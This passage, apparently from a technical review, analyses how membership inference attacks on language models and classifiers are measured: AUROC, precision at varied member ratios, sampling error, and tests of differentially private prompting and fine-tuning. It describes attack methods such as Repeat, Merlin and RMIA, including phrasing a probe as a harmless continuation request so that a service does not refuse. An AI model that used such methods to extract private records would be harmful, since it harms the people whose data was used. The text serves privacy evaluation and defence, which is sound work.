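precision ≤ (1 − f(α)) / (1 − f(α) + γα)

For ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵, an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members per member, the attacker's advantage could be as high as 0.98, but the precision could not exceed about 50%. The simple odds limit would give a maximum precision of 60% because it allows the TPR to be e⁵, or about 148, times the FPR. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR can be at most about 99 times the FPR.

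### Precision in experiments

Jayaraman and colleagues then varied the ratio in practice. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 records each and tested them with between 1,000 and 100,000 non-members. One attack flags records with a low loss. Another, called Merlin, adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises, on the theory that training leaves its records near a low point of the loss. Morgan combines the two and flags a record only if it has a high Merlin count and a loss within a chosen band. For networks trained without differential privacy on shopping records, the highest precision of each attack was as follows:

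| Members : non-members | Flagging every record | Low loss | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 91% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 2:1 | 67% | 84.5% | 97.2% | 100% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 73.0% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 57.6% | 84.0% | 99.1% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 21.2% | 69.7% | 97.5% |

The low-loss column follows the formula almost exactly. A precision of 73.0% at 1:1 means the TPR is 2.7 times the FPR, which predicts a precision of 21.3% at 1:10. The attack's advantage (TPR minus FPR) stayed nearly constant across the ratios, as expected.

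Morgan's precision barely fell, because its TPR was far larger than its FPR. It achieved this by flagging very few records, so its advantage at 1:1 was only 0.1 percentage points, or about ten of the 10,000 members.

For networks trained with differential privacy, the best precision was about 48% at 1:2 and 17% at 1:10, and Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that these models are not vulnerable when non-members outnumber members. But flagging every record as a member would give 33% and 9%, so at both ratios the attack roughly doubled the odds that a flagged record was a member. Precision was lower at 1:10 mostly because members were a smaller share of the records. Morgan's precision of 95% at 1:1 against a model with ε = 10 is harder to reconcile with these results. It implies a TPR 19 times the FPR, which would still give 66% precision at 1:10. The 95% had an error of 10 percentage points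 over five models and probably came from a few flagged records.

### Sampling noise

A measured AUROC varies with the sample of records, and this variation does depend on the size of each group. For an attack that learns nothing, its size has an exact formula. Suppose that the test has m members and n non-members, with no tied scores. Rank all the scores from 1 for the lowest to m + n for the highest, and let W be the sum of the members' ranks. A member's rank counts the non-members below it, the members below it and the member itself. Subtracting the counts of members, which total m(m + 1)/2, leaves the number of correctly ranked pairs:

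AUROC = (W − m(m + 1)/2) / (mn)

If the model leaks nothing, the members' ranks are a random selection of m numbers from 1 to m + n. The sum of such a selection has variance mn(m + n + 1)/12. Dividing by (mn)² gives the variance of the AUROC, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error at chance = √((m + n + 1)/(12mn))

If an attack performs at chance and no scores are tied, the standard error of its AUROC is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)), where m is the number of members and n the number of non-members. With 40 members and 40 non-members, the standard error is √(81/19,200), or about 0.065. With 40 members and 160 non-members, it is √(201/76,800), or about 0.051. A measured AUROC of 0.60 is therefore about 1.5 standard errors above chance in the balanced test and about 2 in the unbalanced one.

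With 40 members, increasing the number of non-members from 40 to 160 reduces the standard error of the AUROC by only a fifth, because the noise from the 40 members remains. Even with unlimited non-members, the standard error would be 0.046. With 200 records in total, an even split gives a standard error of 0.041, which is lower than that of a split of 40 members and 160 non-members. About 120 members and 120 non-members are needed to distinguish an AUROC of 0.575, the Gaussian limit for ε = 1, from chance by two standard errors.

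Having more non-members helps to measure low false positive rates (FPRs). With 40 non-members, one false positive gives an FPR of 2.5%, so the test cannot estimate the true positive rate at an FPR of 1%. With 160, each false positive adds about 0.6 percentage points to the FPR.

When the AUROC is not 0.5, its standard error depends on the shape of the score distributions. Researchers usually estimate it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test records with replacement many times and calculating the AUROC of each sample. *CheckMIABench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on pre-trained language models, uses 1,000 resamples when it tests whether a classifier can separate 1,000 members from 1,000 non-members by their text alone. With that many records, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.5 is 0.013. Resampling the records of one model does not capture the variation between training runs,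 so measuring that variation requires more runs.

### Attacks that learn from labelled records

In some attacks, the attacker trains a classifier on records whose membership is known, instead of using a fixed scoring rule. Changing the ratio of members to non-members in these records may change the classifier and the AUROC.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) varied the ratio of members to non-members in an attack on retrieval systems, which look up documents in a database and add them to the prompt. The attack sends the system only the question from a question-and-answer record, then measures how many word sequences the reply shares with the record and how confidently the model generated the reply. A logistic regression, trained on known members and non-members, combines the two measurements into a score. The experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat and 2,000 records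 from a public set of search questions.

| Share of members | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.709 |
| 70% | 0.769 | 0.721 | 0.710 |
| 80% | 0.656 | 0.579 | 0.593 |
| 90% | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.660 |

Makhlouf and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that with more members, the classifier has fewer non-members to learn from. The second is that questions about non-members may retrieve related documents from the database, so the replies resemble those for members. This second effect would grow with the share of members only if the database changed along with the test records.

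The ratio appears to have changed the mix of members and non-members in the classifier's training data more than in the records it scored. If 90% of the scored records had been members, flagging all of them as members would have given a precision of 0.90, but the attack's precision was 0.66. Random scores would also have given an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.90. A roughly balanced scored set would explain both the attack's precision and its area under the curve.

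Even so, a shortage of non-members does not fully explain the lower AUROC. Changing the ratio mainly shifts the constant term of a logistic regression, which makes it predict "member" more often but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The AUROC falls only if the classifier also estimates the weights of its two measurements less accurately, and 200 non-members should be enough to estimate two weights.

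Part of the pattern may be noise. Six of the paper's experiments include the same default setting, with 80% members, and their AUROCs for it range from 0.620 to 0.690. Every accuracy in these experiments is a whole percentage, which is consistent with scoring 100 records. If 50 were members and 50 were non-members, the standard error of the AUROC at chance would be 0.058. The drop from about 0.78 to about 0.67 is larger than the spread between the six repeats, but one result per ratio is weak evidence for a trend. A cleaner test would train the classifier once, on separate records, and vary only the ratio of members to non-members among the records it scores.

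### Non-members from another source

Researchers who need more non-members may take them from another collection. This changes the distribution of the data as well as the ratio, and the change in distribution can raise or lower the AUROC. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that reached an AUROC of 1.0 when it compared training records from two audio collections, Clotho and SPGISpeech. Every record was a member, so the attack was detecting which collection each record came from.

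AUROC is an average over member/non-member pairs, so its value for a mixed test set is the average of the values for each source of non-members, weighted by the number of non-members from each. Suppose an attack performs at chance against 40 matched non-members, and a researcher adds 120 from a source that the attack can distinguish perfectly from the members. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, even though there is no membership leakage. If the added records were easier to predict than the members, the AUROC would fall below 0.5. This problem is common in tests on pre-trained models, and reporting a separate AUROC for each source would expose it.

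### Confident identification of a few members

Even with a matched test set, the same AUROC can describe very different attacks. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for each person. The first is a serious breach for a few people, while the second is nearly useless. Carlini and colleagues give the first an AUROC of about 0.51, but counting pairs of members and non-members gives 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.5005, which no experiment of ordinary size could distinguish from chance.

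Recognising non-members also raises AUROC as much as recognising members does. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and attacked it with a loss threshold, which guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. The 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all non-members, but of the 1% with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. At every FPR below 20%, the attack found no more members than random guessing would.

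For random guessing, three quarters of the area under the ROC curve lies where the FPR is above 50%, so ranking attacks by AUROC can put them in the wrong order. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tests two attacks on image classifiers. One is a simple threshold, and the other is a less compute-intensive version of LiRA that trains shadow models only on data without the record being tested. The simple threshold had the higher AUROC, 0.60 against 0.56. But at an FPR of 0.1%, it found only 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while LiRA found 3.3%.

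Differential privacy rules out the extreme case, since at δ = 10⁻⁵ no attack can identify more than one in 100,000 members with certainty. The criticism is more serious for models that have no differential privacy guarantee, or whose ε is so large that the limit allows a high TPR at a very low FPR.

### Realistic ratios

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) objects to balanced test sets because members are usually a small part of the population an attacker might ask about. In the paper's example, an attack finds every member and wrongly flags 5% of non-members. If half of 2,000 people are members, the attack's precision is 95%. If only 1% are members, it flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so its precision is 17%.

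They apply this to a model trained on 10,000 Texas hospital records. They estimate that there are 30 non-members per member if the attacker knows which hospitals supplied the data, and 240 if the attacker knows only that the patients are Texans. From published ROC curves, they conclude that an early attack by Shokri and colleagues is nearly harmless at these ratios, and that even LiRA reaches 95% precision for only one target in 8,000.

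The first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow from the numbers they list. For the early attack, they read off a TPR of 0.03% at an FPR of 0.001%, which gives a precision of 50% at 1:30 and 11% at 1:240. For LiRA, they read off a TPR of 10% at the same FPR, which gives 99.7% at 1:30 and 98% at 1:240. They also put the population of Texas at 2.4 million, less than a tenth of the real figure. At 1:3,000, which is closer to the true ratio, LiRA's precision would still be 77%. A low base rate defeats an attack that only doubles or triples the odds of membership, but it offers little protection when the attack multiplies them by 10,000. That multiplier is uncertain here, since an FPR of 0.001% is less than one false positive in a dataset of 67,000 records.

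Jebreel and colleagues tested LiRA's precision when the attacker must also choose a threshold without seeing the target's scores. They trained 256 image classifiers, treated each in turn as the target, and set its threshold to the median of the thresholds that gave an FPR of 0.001% on the others. They did this with ordinary training, with stronger measures against overfitting, and with those measures plus a pre-trained starting model.

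| Training on CIFAR-10 images | AUROC | Members flagged | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.76 | 4.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 0.66 | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pre-trained | 0.57 | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold on the target model's own scores, precision was 100% at every ratio. Each test had about 30,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allowed no false positives. With thresholds from the other models, the actual FPR in the last row averaged 0.017%. They therefore attribute the loss of precision to the combination of badly placed thresholds and few members.

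Precision varies widely around the averages in the last row. The attack flags about 25 members per classifier in that row. With no false positives, precision is 100% at every ratio, but a single false positive lowers it to about 20% at 1% members. The standard deviation of 45 percentage points around the average of 49.1% fits a mixture of such cases. These experiments used classifiers for images and tables, so the size of these effects may differ for language models, but the same arithmetic applies.

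The low ratios also assume an attacker with little background knowledge. A near-even prior can be realistic for an attacker who knows more. In the Texas example, knowing which hospitals took part changes the odds from 1:240 to 1:30. An attacker who also knows that a person stayed in one of those hospitals faces odds of about 1:5, because the model trained on roughly a sixth of the records. If an organisation trains on a random half of a known customer list, the prior is exactly even. An author with other reasons to suspect that a company used a particular book may start from similar odds. Someone who asks whether a colleague's report is in their employer's document database may start from higher odds.

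Balanced sets are also reasonable when the aim is to compare attacks. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) used them to test whether an attacker who sees only predicted labels can match one who sees probabilities. Both attackers face the same records, so the answer does not depend on how common members are in the world. Francis and Wagner accept this use but object that readers then take the results as a measure of risk.

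### AUROC, precision-recall area and TPR at a low FPR

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for the TPR. The area under it is close to the average of the precision values measured each time the threshold passes a member. In the eight-record example, the precision at the four members is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, with an average of 0.83. With four copies of each non-member, it is 1, 1, 3/7 and 4/16, with an average of 0.67.

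| Measure | 4 members, 4 non-members | 4 members, 16 non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR with no false positives | 50% | 50% |
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Average precision of random scores in a large test | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight than AUROC to the highest-scoring records. But its value at chance equals the share of members, so 0.67 is chance level when two-thirds of the records are members and better than chance when half are. Readers therefore need to know the member ratio in both tests to compare their areas.

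The TPR at a low FPR does not depend on the ratio, and readers can combine it with the FPR to calculate precision at any ratio they think realistic. Carlini and colleagues prefer it to precision and recall because the share of members in the population is often unknown. Francis and Wagner would rather see precision-recall curves at a standard set of ratios, such as 1:2, 1:5, 1:10 and 1:50, because readers can judge risk from them directly. Both proposals need a ROC curve with enough detail at low FPRs, but most published curves use a linear scale, which makes that region hard to read.

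Measurements at a low FPR are less stable than AUROC because they depend on a few extreme scores. In one experiment by Jebreel and colleagues, the thresholds for an FPR of 0.1% typically differed from their median by 7.5%, and those for 0.001% by 27%. The set of records flagged at the lowest FPRs also changed a lot when they repeated the training. With 40 members, the TPR can only change in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the maximum TPR of 2.0% that Gaussian noise at ε = 1 allows at an FPR of 1%. A small test can therefore provide some information about AUROC, but almost none about how well an attack identifies members with confidence.

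Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUROC are insufficient for language models. They ask researchers to report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less, measure how well calibrated the scores are, and take members and non-members from the same period. They concede that AUROC is familiar and makes results easier to reproduce and compare. They base their argument on a review of four earlier studies and present no new measurements.

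Their requests are sensible, but the replacement they propose depends on the ratio of members to non-members, unlike AUROC. It combines five signs of leakage into a score for each record, then averages the scores over all members and non-members in the test set. In their example, members average about 0.55 and non-members about 0.525, so the same model and attack score 0.538 with equal numbers of each and 0.530 with four non-members per member.

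## Experiments on private examples placed in prompts

In theory, the privacy budget limits an attack's AUROC, and the ratio of members to non-members does not affect it. This is convenient to test with prompts, because an experimenter can swap private examples in and out without training a model. Joo and colleagues varied both the budget and the ratio in one experiment. Two other groups tested different protections on the same public datasets, and their results show how much AUROC depends on the design of the attack.

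### The repeat attack

Joo and colleagues used the Repeat attack of Wen and colleagues, which gives the model the opening words of a record and measures how closely its continuation matches the rest of the record. Wen and colleagues also tried asking the model "Have you seen this sentence before?", but a service may refuse to answer that, whereas a request to continue a sentence looks ordinary.

Joo and colleagues give examples of similarity scores from attacks on patients' questions to doctors. In one successful attack, the model reproduced a question about a 55-year-old mother's abdominal pain almost word for word, including her blood test result, and the similarity was 0.985. In a failed attack, the model received six words about a former boyfriend and continued with an amicable break-up, while the real question was about a possible pregnancy. The similarity was still 0.764, probably in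 part because the two texts share their opening words. A wrong continuation can therefore score fairly high, which fits the advice of Wen and colleagues to set the threshold between 0.8 and 0.9.

Membership inference attacks can be strong on unprotected prompts. In one setting, Wen and colleagues report an advantage of 73.0% for Repeat, 67.8% for their label-based Brainwash attack, and 81.2% for a combination of the two. For an attack that answers only "yes" or "no", an advantage of 73.0% means an AUROC of 0.865. Wen and colleagues describe prompts with at most eight examples as typical, and found that leakage depended on the number of examples and their position in the prompt.

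Kulkarni and colleagues point out that Repeat needs long replies, which a provider may cut short to save money or improve security. They developed another text-only attack for services that search a private collection for examples similar to the user's query. The attacker submits only the beginning of a document, together with a question about it. If the document is in the collection, the search is likely to put its full text and the correct answer in the prompt, so the model can answer even when the attacker supplies only a few words. If it isn't, the model tends to reply that it lacks the information. The attacker repeats the question with longer and longer beginnings and adds up the replies' similarity to the true answer, giving the most weight to the shortest beginnings. This attack and a related one that uses a reference model outperformed three earlier attacks in many of their tests.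 A low AUROC for Repeat therefore doesn't rule out a better attack by someone who sees only text.

### Building a private answer from public ones

The protection that Joo and colleagues tested is called semantic group aggregation (SGA). It answers a query in four steps:

1. The system draws private examples at random and divides them into small groups. It does the same with public examples.
2. It puts each group into a separate prompt with the user's query and collects the model's answers.
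3. It converts all the answers to embeddings and clusters them with a differentially private algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly splits the answers, choosing each split at random with a preference for sparse regions. It adds noise to the number of answers in each cluster and to the position of each cluster's centre.
4. For each of the largest clusters, it takes the public answer nearest to the noisy centre. The model sees these candidates and one public example, and picks the final answer.

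Step 4 uses only public text and the noisy results of step 3, so by the post-processing property it uses no more of the privacy budget. However, the stated ε does not cover the number of answers or the width of the intervals used for splitting. Joo and colleagues treat both as public, although the original clustering algorithm uses part of its budget to protect them.

The random draw in step 1 lowers ε, as random batches do in DP-SGD. If the rest of the procedure has a budget of ε and the system draws a share q of the records, the budget for the whole procedure is

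ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With 400 examples drawn from 2,600, for instance, an ε of 1 falls to about 0.23.

The repeat attack is poorly suited to SGA. Even if the model completed a patient's question word for word under every private prompt, those completions would stay inside the system, and the candidates would be public answers with a similar meaning. The near-perfect copying in the successful example above is therefore very unlikely at any ε.

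Leakage is also easy to avoid if the private examples barely affect the answers. On medical questions at ε = 1, SGA scored 22.2 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, while a model that saw only public examples from another medical website scored 21.6. SGA scored lower on ROUGE-1, another overlap measure (25.9 against 28.3). It scored higher on ROUGE-1 when summarising dialogues (36.6 against 32.5), but it also had public examples from the same collection as the private ones, which the comparison model lacked. These scores therefore do not show how much the private examples contributed.

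### Budgets, ratios and sampling noise

For the attack, Joo and colleagues used a smaller version of SGA, with ten private prompts of two examples each. They tested 40 members against either 40 or 160 non-members, at ε = 1, 3 and 8. They compared the results with two systems that have no privacy guarantee. One combines the ten prompts' answers without noise, and the other puts 20 private examples into a single prompt.

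With OpenAI's GPT models, the AUROC was around or below 0.6 at every ε. Combining answers without noise gave 0.592 in the unbalanced test. Joo and colleagues also attacked LLaMA-8B-Instruct, a model with openly available weights:

| System | AUROC, 40:40 | Standard errors above 0.5 | AUROC, 40:160 | Standard errors above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, ε = 1 | 0.532 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.6 |
| SGA, ε = 3 | 0.558 | 0.9 | 0.538 | 0.7 |
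| SGA, ε = 8 | 0.593 | 1.4 | 0.564 | 1.3 |
| Aggregation without noise | 0.624 | 1.9 | 0.588 | 1.7 |
| Single prompt, no protection | 0.714 | 3.3 | 0.733 | 4.6 |

The standard errors assume an attack at chance and are 0.065 for the balanced test and 0.051 for the unbalanced one. Only the attack on the single unprotected prompt is clearly above chance.

The member ratio made no detectable difference. The two AUROC columns differ by at most 0.036, and the balanced test has the higher AUROC in only three of the five rows. For an attack that performs at chance, the difference has a standard error of about 0.04 if the balanced test's 40 non-members are among the unbalanced test's 160, and about 0.05 if the two tests share only their members. The result agrees with the theory, but a test of this size could easily miss a real difference of 0.05.

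The evidence that the budget matters is slightly stronger. From ε = 1 to ε = 8, the AUROC rises by 0.061 in the balanced test and 0.031 in the unbalanced one. If the scores at the two budgets were unrelated, these differences would have standard errors of 0.09 and 0.07. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because an easy record is likely to score high at both budgets, but calculating them would require each record's score.

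In both tests, the AUROC rises at every step from ε = 1 to the unprotected prompt. If all five systems leaked equally, this order would appear by chance one time in 120. The two tests share their members, so they aren't independent, but leakage probably increases over the whole range. The evidence is weaker for the three private budgets alone, because their expected order would appear by chance one time in six.

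All the private results are far below the limits that ε alone sets, which are 0.731, 0.953 and 0.9997. But the attack scored little higher than the ε = 1 limit even on the unprotected prompt, with 0.714 in the balanced test and 0.733 in the unbalanced one. It therefore cannot show whether SGA meets its privacy guarantee at any of these budgets. Audits with planted records, such as *ContextLeak* (2025), are a more demanding test.

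It is also unclear what counted as a member. Each prompt has room for 20 private examples, but the test has 40 members, and Joo and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have used two sets of prompts, each with 20 of the members, or the system may have drawn 20 of the 40 at random for each query. With random draws, each prompt would omit half of the members, so even an attack that recognised every example in the prompt would have an expected AUROC of only 0.75. The 0.733 for the unprotected prompt would then be close to the maximum.

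The definition of a member also determines which ε applies. If a member is any record the system could have drawn, the lower ε′ from random drawing applies. If a member is a record in the current prompt, the draw has already happened, so the test should use the higher ε of the remaining steps.

### Aggregation without noise

Aggregation without noise gave an AUROC of 0.592, which is 1.8 standard errors above chance. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.69, so the result is compatible with no leakage or with almost as much leakage as the unprotected LLaMA prompt showed. Joo and colleagues suggest that combining answers provides some practical privacy by reducing the influence of each example. The LLaMA results are consistent with this, since aggregation lowered the AUROC by 0.09 in the balanced test and 0.145 in the unbalanced one. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise found that splitting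 examples among several prompts greatly reduced the leakage from their text-only attack.

Some of the protection in SGA may come from keeping the private completions from the user. The version without noise does this too if it also picks its candidates from public answers. In that case, comparing it with a single prompt can't separate this effect from that of combining answers.

Without noise, a single record can still decide the answer. Suppose eleven groups vote on a label and ten of them split five to five, so the eleventh group decides. If it votes "positive" with a certain record and "negative" without it, the released label reveals whether the record is there. An attacker who knows the other examples could search for a query that produces such a tie and then tell with certainty whether the record is there. Adding noise to the counts makes both labels possible in either case. A test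 that averages over 40 ordinary records, with one fixed type of query, would probably never include such a tie.

### Random sampling as a source of privacy

Other methods protect examples by sampling the output from a restricted probability distribution, without adding separate noise. *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs*, by Flemings and colleagues, introduced one such method, DPS-MOZO, which generates text one token at a time. For each private example, the model predicts the next token from a prompt that contains only that example. It also makes a "zero-shot" prediction from a prompt with no examples. DPS-MOZO mixes each one-example prediction with the zero-shot one, limiting the weight of the private part so that the mixture stays close to the zero-shot prediction. It then multiplies the mixtures together, rescales the probabilities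 to add up to 1, and draws a token.

Suppose that a private example raises the probability of the word "Sports" from 0.30 to 0.90. In a simple weighted average with 10% of the weight on the private prediction, the probability is 0.36. The example has only a small effect on the odds of each token, so a single random draw reveals little about it.

*Private PoEtry*, by Romijnders and colleagues, also asks the model once per private example and multiplies the predictions, but it limits each example's influence by clipping. For a choice between labels, the system takes the logarithm of the probability that each example gives to each label. It raises any value below −2 to −2, so a label with a probability under 13.5% counts as if it had 13.5%. (The paper's formula sets such values to zero, which would make the least likely labels look certain. Its description of the method and its results fit a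 floor of −2.) The system adds up the clipped logarithms for each label and draws a label y with probability proportional to

exp( (ε / 4) · Σ clipped log p(y | example) )

The 4 is twice the clipping limit. Replacing one example can change each label's sum by at most 2, and therefore any label's probability by at most a factor of e^ε. The guarantee covers replacement directly, so it suits a prompt with a fixed number of examples. It applies to one label, and each further answer uses more of the privacy budget.

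The answers can still be useful if there are enough examples. Suppose there are two labels, and the prediction from each example assigns 65% probability to the correct one. With two examples and ε = 1, the system draws the correct label 58% of the time. With 20 examples, this rises to 96%, because the agreement accumulates while each example's influence stays fixed. Earlier methods count each prediction as one vote, so they treat a 65% prediction the same as a 99% one.

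Both groups measured leakage by the probability of a record's true label. Both papers used AG News and TREC, a collection of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. *Private PoEtry* also used DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 classes, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model had to give the first digit of the answer.

| Method | Dataset | AUROC, unprotected | AUROC, ε = 8 | AUROC, ε = 1 |
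|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS-MOZO | AG News | 0.782 | 0.518 | 0.504 |
| DPS-MOZO | TREC | 0.757 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| PoEtry | AG News | 0.600 | – | 0.529 |
| PoEtry | DBpedia | 0.569 | – | 0.498 |
| PoEtry | TREC | 0.636 | – | 0.538 |
| PoEtry | GSM8k | 0.939 | – | 0.535 |

The DPS-MOZO test compared one member, the example in the prompt, with 50 non-members and repeated this five times. With one member per run, the AUROC is the share of the 50 non-members that score below it. At chance, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.13, so the unprotected scores are only about two standard errors above 0.5. The difference between ε = 8 and ε = 1 is far too small to attribute to the budget. All four protected scores are closer to 0.5 than the average of five random rankings would usually be, so the published averages may include more than five runs.

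Romijnders and colleagues attacked 1,000 members, 20 in each of 50 randomly chosen sets of examples. They do not give the number of non-members. If it was also 1,000, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.5 would be 0.013, and three of the four results at ε = 1 would be between two and three standard errors above 0.5. This would mean a little leakage remains, which a budget of 1 allows. But the 20 members in each set share a context, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

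The GSM8k result is the clearest sign that private examples can be protected and still be useful. The model answered 14% of the problems correctly without examples, 46% with 20 unprotected examples and 43% with PoEtry at ε = 1. The attack's AUROC fell from 0.939 to 0.535. The model may still copy a member's answer when the prompt contains that example, but the other 19 prompts don't contain it, and clipping limits how much one prompt can add to the total.

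### What the attacker sees and what the guarantee covers

The three experiments gave their attackers different information:

| | SGA | DPS-MOZO | PoEtry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack uses | generated text | probability of the true label | probability of the true label |
| The guarantee covers | the released answer | the sampled tokens | the sampled label |
| A member is | one of 40 private records | the only example in the prompt | one of 20 examples |
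| Members to non-members | 1:1 and 1:4 | 1:50 | not stated |

In the SGA experiment, the attacker saw only what a user would see, but in the others the attacker also saw probabilities that the real system would hide. Flemings and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker sees only tokens, and Romijnders and colleagues describe their score as a proxy for an attack on sampled labels.

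Both methods protect privacy by drawing the label at random, so the probabilities before the draw are not protected. Suppose that including a record raises the probability of its true label from 0.90 to 0.92. One sampled label provides almost no evidence of which probability produced it. But an attacker who sees the exact probability and knows the other examples can calculate both values and tell with certainty whether the record is there. The AUROC limit for ε = 1 does not apply to this attacker.

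An AUROC that pools many records can still be close to 0.5 in this situation. The probability of the true label may be 0.99 for an easy news item and 0.40 for a difficult one, so a shift of 0.02 rarely changes which of two records ranks higher. If the experiment instead compared a single record's probability with and without membership, the same shift could give an AUROC of 1. The low scores therefore do not show that a provider could safely return probabilities along with the protected answers. They also do not test the guarantee, which concerns sampled outputs for a fixed record.

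### Why the unprotected results differ

On AG News without protection, the same kind of score gave an AUROC of 0.782 in one experiment and 0.600 in the other. The number of examples in the prompt probably explains part of the gap. Flemings and colleagues used only one, so the model had a single answer to copy. Romijnders and colleagues used 20, and the model had to find the matching one. The small number of members in the first experiment may also explain some of the gap.

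Task difficulty also matters. A label-based attack works when the model is more confident about a member's label than a non-member's. If the model already labels nearly all non-members correctly, there is little room for a difference. In *Private PoEtry*, the unprotected model's accuracy with 20 or 25 examples was 92% on DBpedia, 88% on AG News, 81% on TREC and 46% on GSM8k. The respective AUROCs were 0.569, 0.600, 0.636 and 0.939, rising as accuracy fell. Romijnders and colleagues point instead to the longer prompts in GSM8k. Four datasets are too few to show which explanation is right, but one would expect this order if difficulty were the main cause.

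A better attack would probably have found more leakage on the easier tasks. Romijnders and colleagues call theirs a likelihood ratio attack but omit the reference model, arguing that the task is new to the language model, so a reference would give every label the same probability. This is nearly true for GSM8k, where accuracy without examples was 14%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. But the assumption fails for AG News, where the model chose correctly among four topics 65% of the time without examples. An attacker could correct for easy records by running the same model with an empty prompt and subtracting the result, which would take almost no extra computation.

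The repeat attack of Joo and colleagues depends less on such differences in difficulty, because a patient's question is long and contains many details that the model could hardly guess. This gives the attacker far more to recognise than a single label would. However, the attack works only if the model, given the first few words of one of 20 examples, continues that example and not another.

The fall in AUROC is a poor way to compare protections. At ε = 1, PoEtry lowered the AUROC by 0.40 on GSM8k and by only 0.07 on AG News, but the protected scores were almost the same, at 0.535 and 0.529. The falls differed mostly because the attack worked much better on GSM8k before protection.

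## Experiments on models fine-tuned with differential privacy

The guarantee from DP-SGD still holds when the attacker sees token probabilities, unlike the guarantees in the prompt experiments. Researchers can therefore use these probabilities to attack a fine-tuned model and compare the AUROC directly with the theoretical limit.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran experiments on nine small language models fine-tuned with differential privacy. They wanted to know whether private fine-tuning data leaks more when it resembles the public pre-training data.

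### Models, data and training

The experiments required models whose pre-training data is public. Seven of the nine models, from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, were trained on the Pile, an 800 GB collection of English text and code. The other two are OLMo models, which have their own open training data. Marek and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-4 because their interfaces don't offer private fine-tuning or return detailed probabilities, and nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

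For the Pile models, the data close to the pre-training data consisted of books, GitHub code and Enron emails from the Pile itself. The models had trained on one set of the books but had not seen the other portions. The distant data was SAMSum, a set of English chat dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia. Distances computed from sentence embeddings support this grouping, but only narrowly for the dialogues. The distances were 0.017 to 0.020 for the close sets, 0.025 for the dialogues and 0.056 for German Wikipedia.

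The group compared four ways of adapting a model. For Pythia 1B, the main test case, they differ widely in how many parameters they train:

- Full fine-tuning updates all one billion parameters.
- Head fine-tuning updates only the last layer, about 100 million parameters.
- LoRA freezes the model and adds a product of two small matrices to its weight matrices, about one million parameters in total.
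- Prefix tuning also freezes the model and learns artificial context vectors that each layer reads before the text, about 130 million parameters.

All four methods used DP-SGD's clipping and noise. The main results are for no privacy (ε = ∞), ε = 8 and ε = 0.1. The training program joined all texts end to end and cut them into 256-token chunks, and the privacy guarantee covers one chunk. A random search set the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. Its goal was similar validation losses across the four methods, because a model that fits its training data more closely is easier to attack.

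### The RMIA attack

The main attack was the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) of Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri. Marek and colleagues adapted it to text by using losses in place of output probabilities:

1. The attacker divides the text's loss under the target model by its loss under a reference model. A low ratio means that the target predicts the text unusually well.
2. The attacker computes the same ratio for a sample of other texts from the same population.
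3. The score is the share of these texts whose ratio is higher than that of the text under attack.

For example, a text with a loss of 2.0 under the target model and 2.5 under the reference model has a ratio of 0.80. If four comparison texts have ratios of 0.78, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.96, three are higher, so the score is 0.75. The full method has two more settings. One makes the comparison in step 3 stricter or looser, but the simple version above often worked best. The other rescales the reference loss and had little effect.

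If the attacker compares every record with the same texts, steps 2 and 3 don't change the order of the records, apart from ties. AUROC depends only on that order, so the ratio from step 1 should work about as well alone as the full attack. With the same reference model, the two had the same average AUROC at all three budgets. RMIA's strength in this benchmark therefore comes from its reference model.

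The group used two kinds of reference model. The weaker one is the base model, Pythia 1B before fine-tuning. The stronger one is another copy of Pythia 1B, fine-tuned in the same way as the target on a different split of the same dataset. A model fine-tuned on some dialogues predicts all dialogues better, so a lower loss than the base model's partly reflects the format rather than membership. In theory, the stronger reference gives a fairer comparison because it has learned the same format, which cancels this effect.

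### How the reference model changes the result

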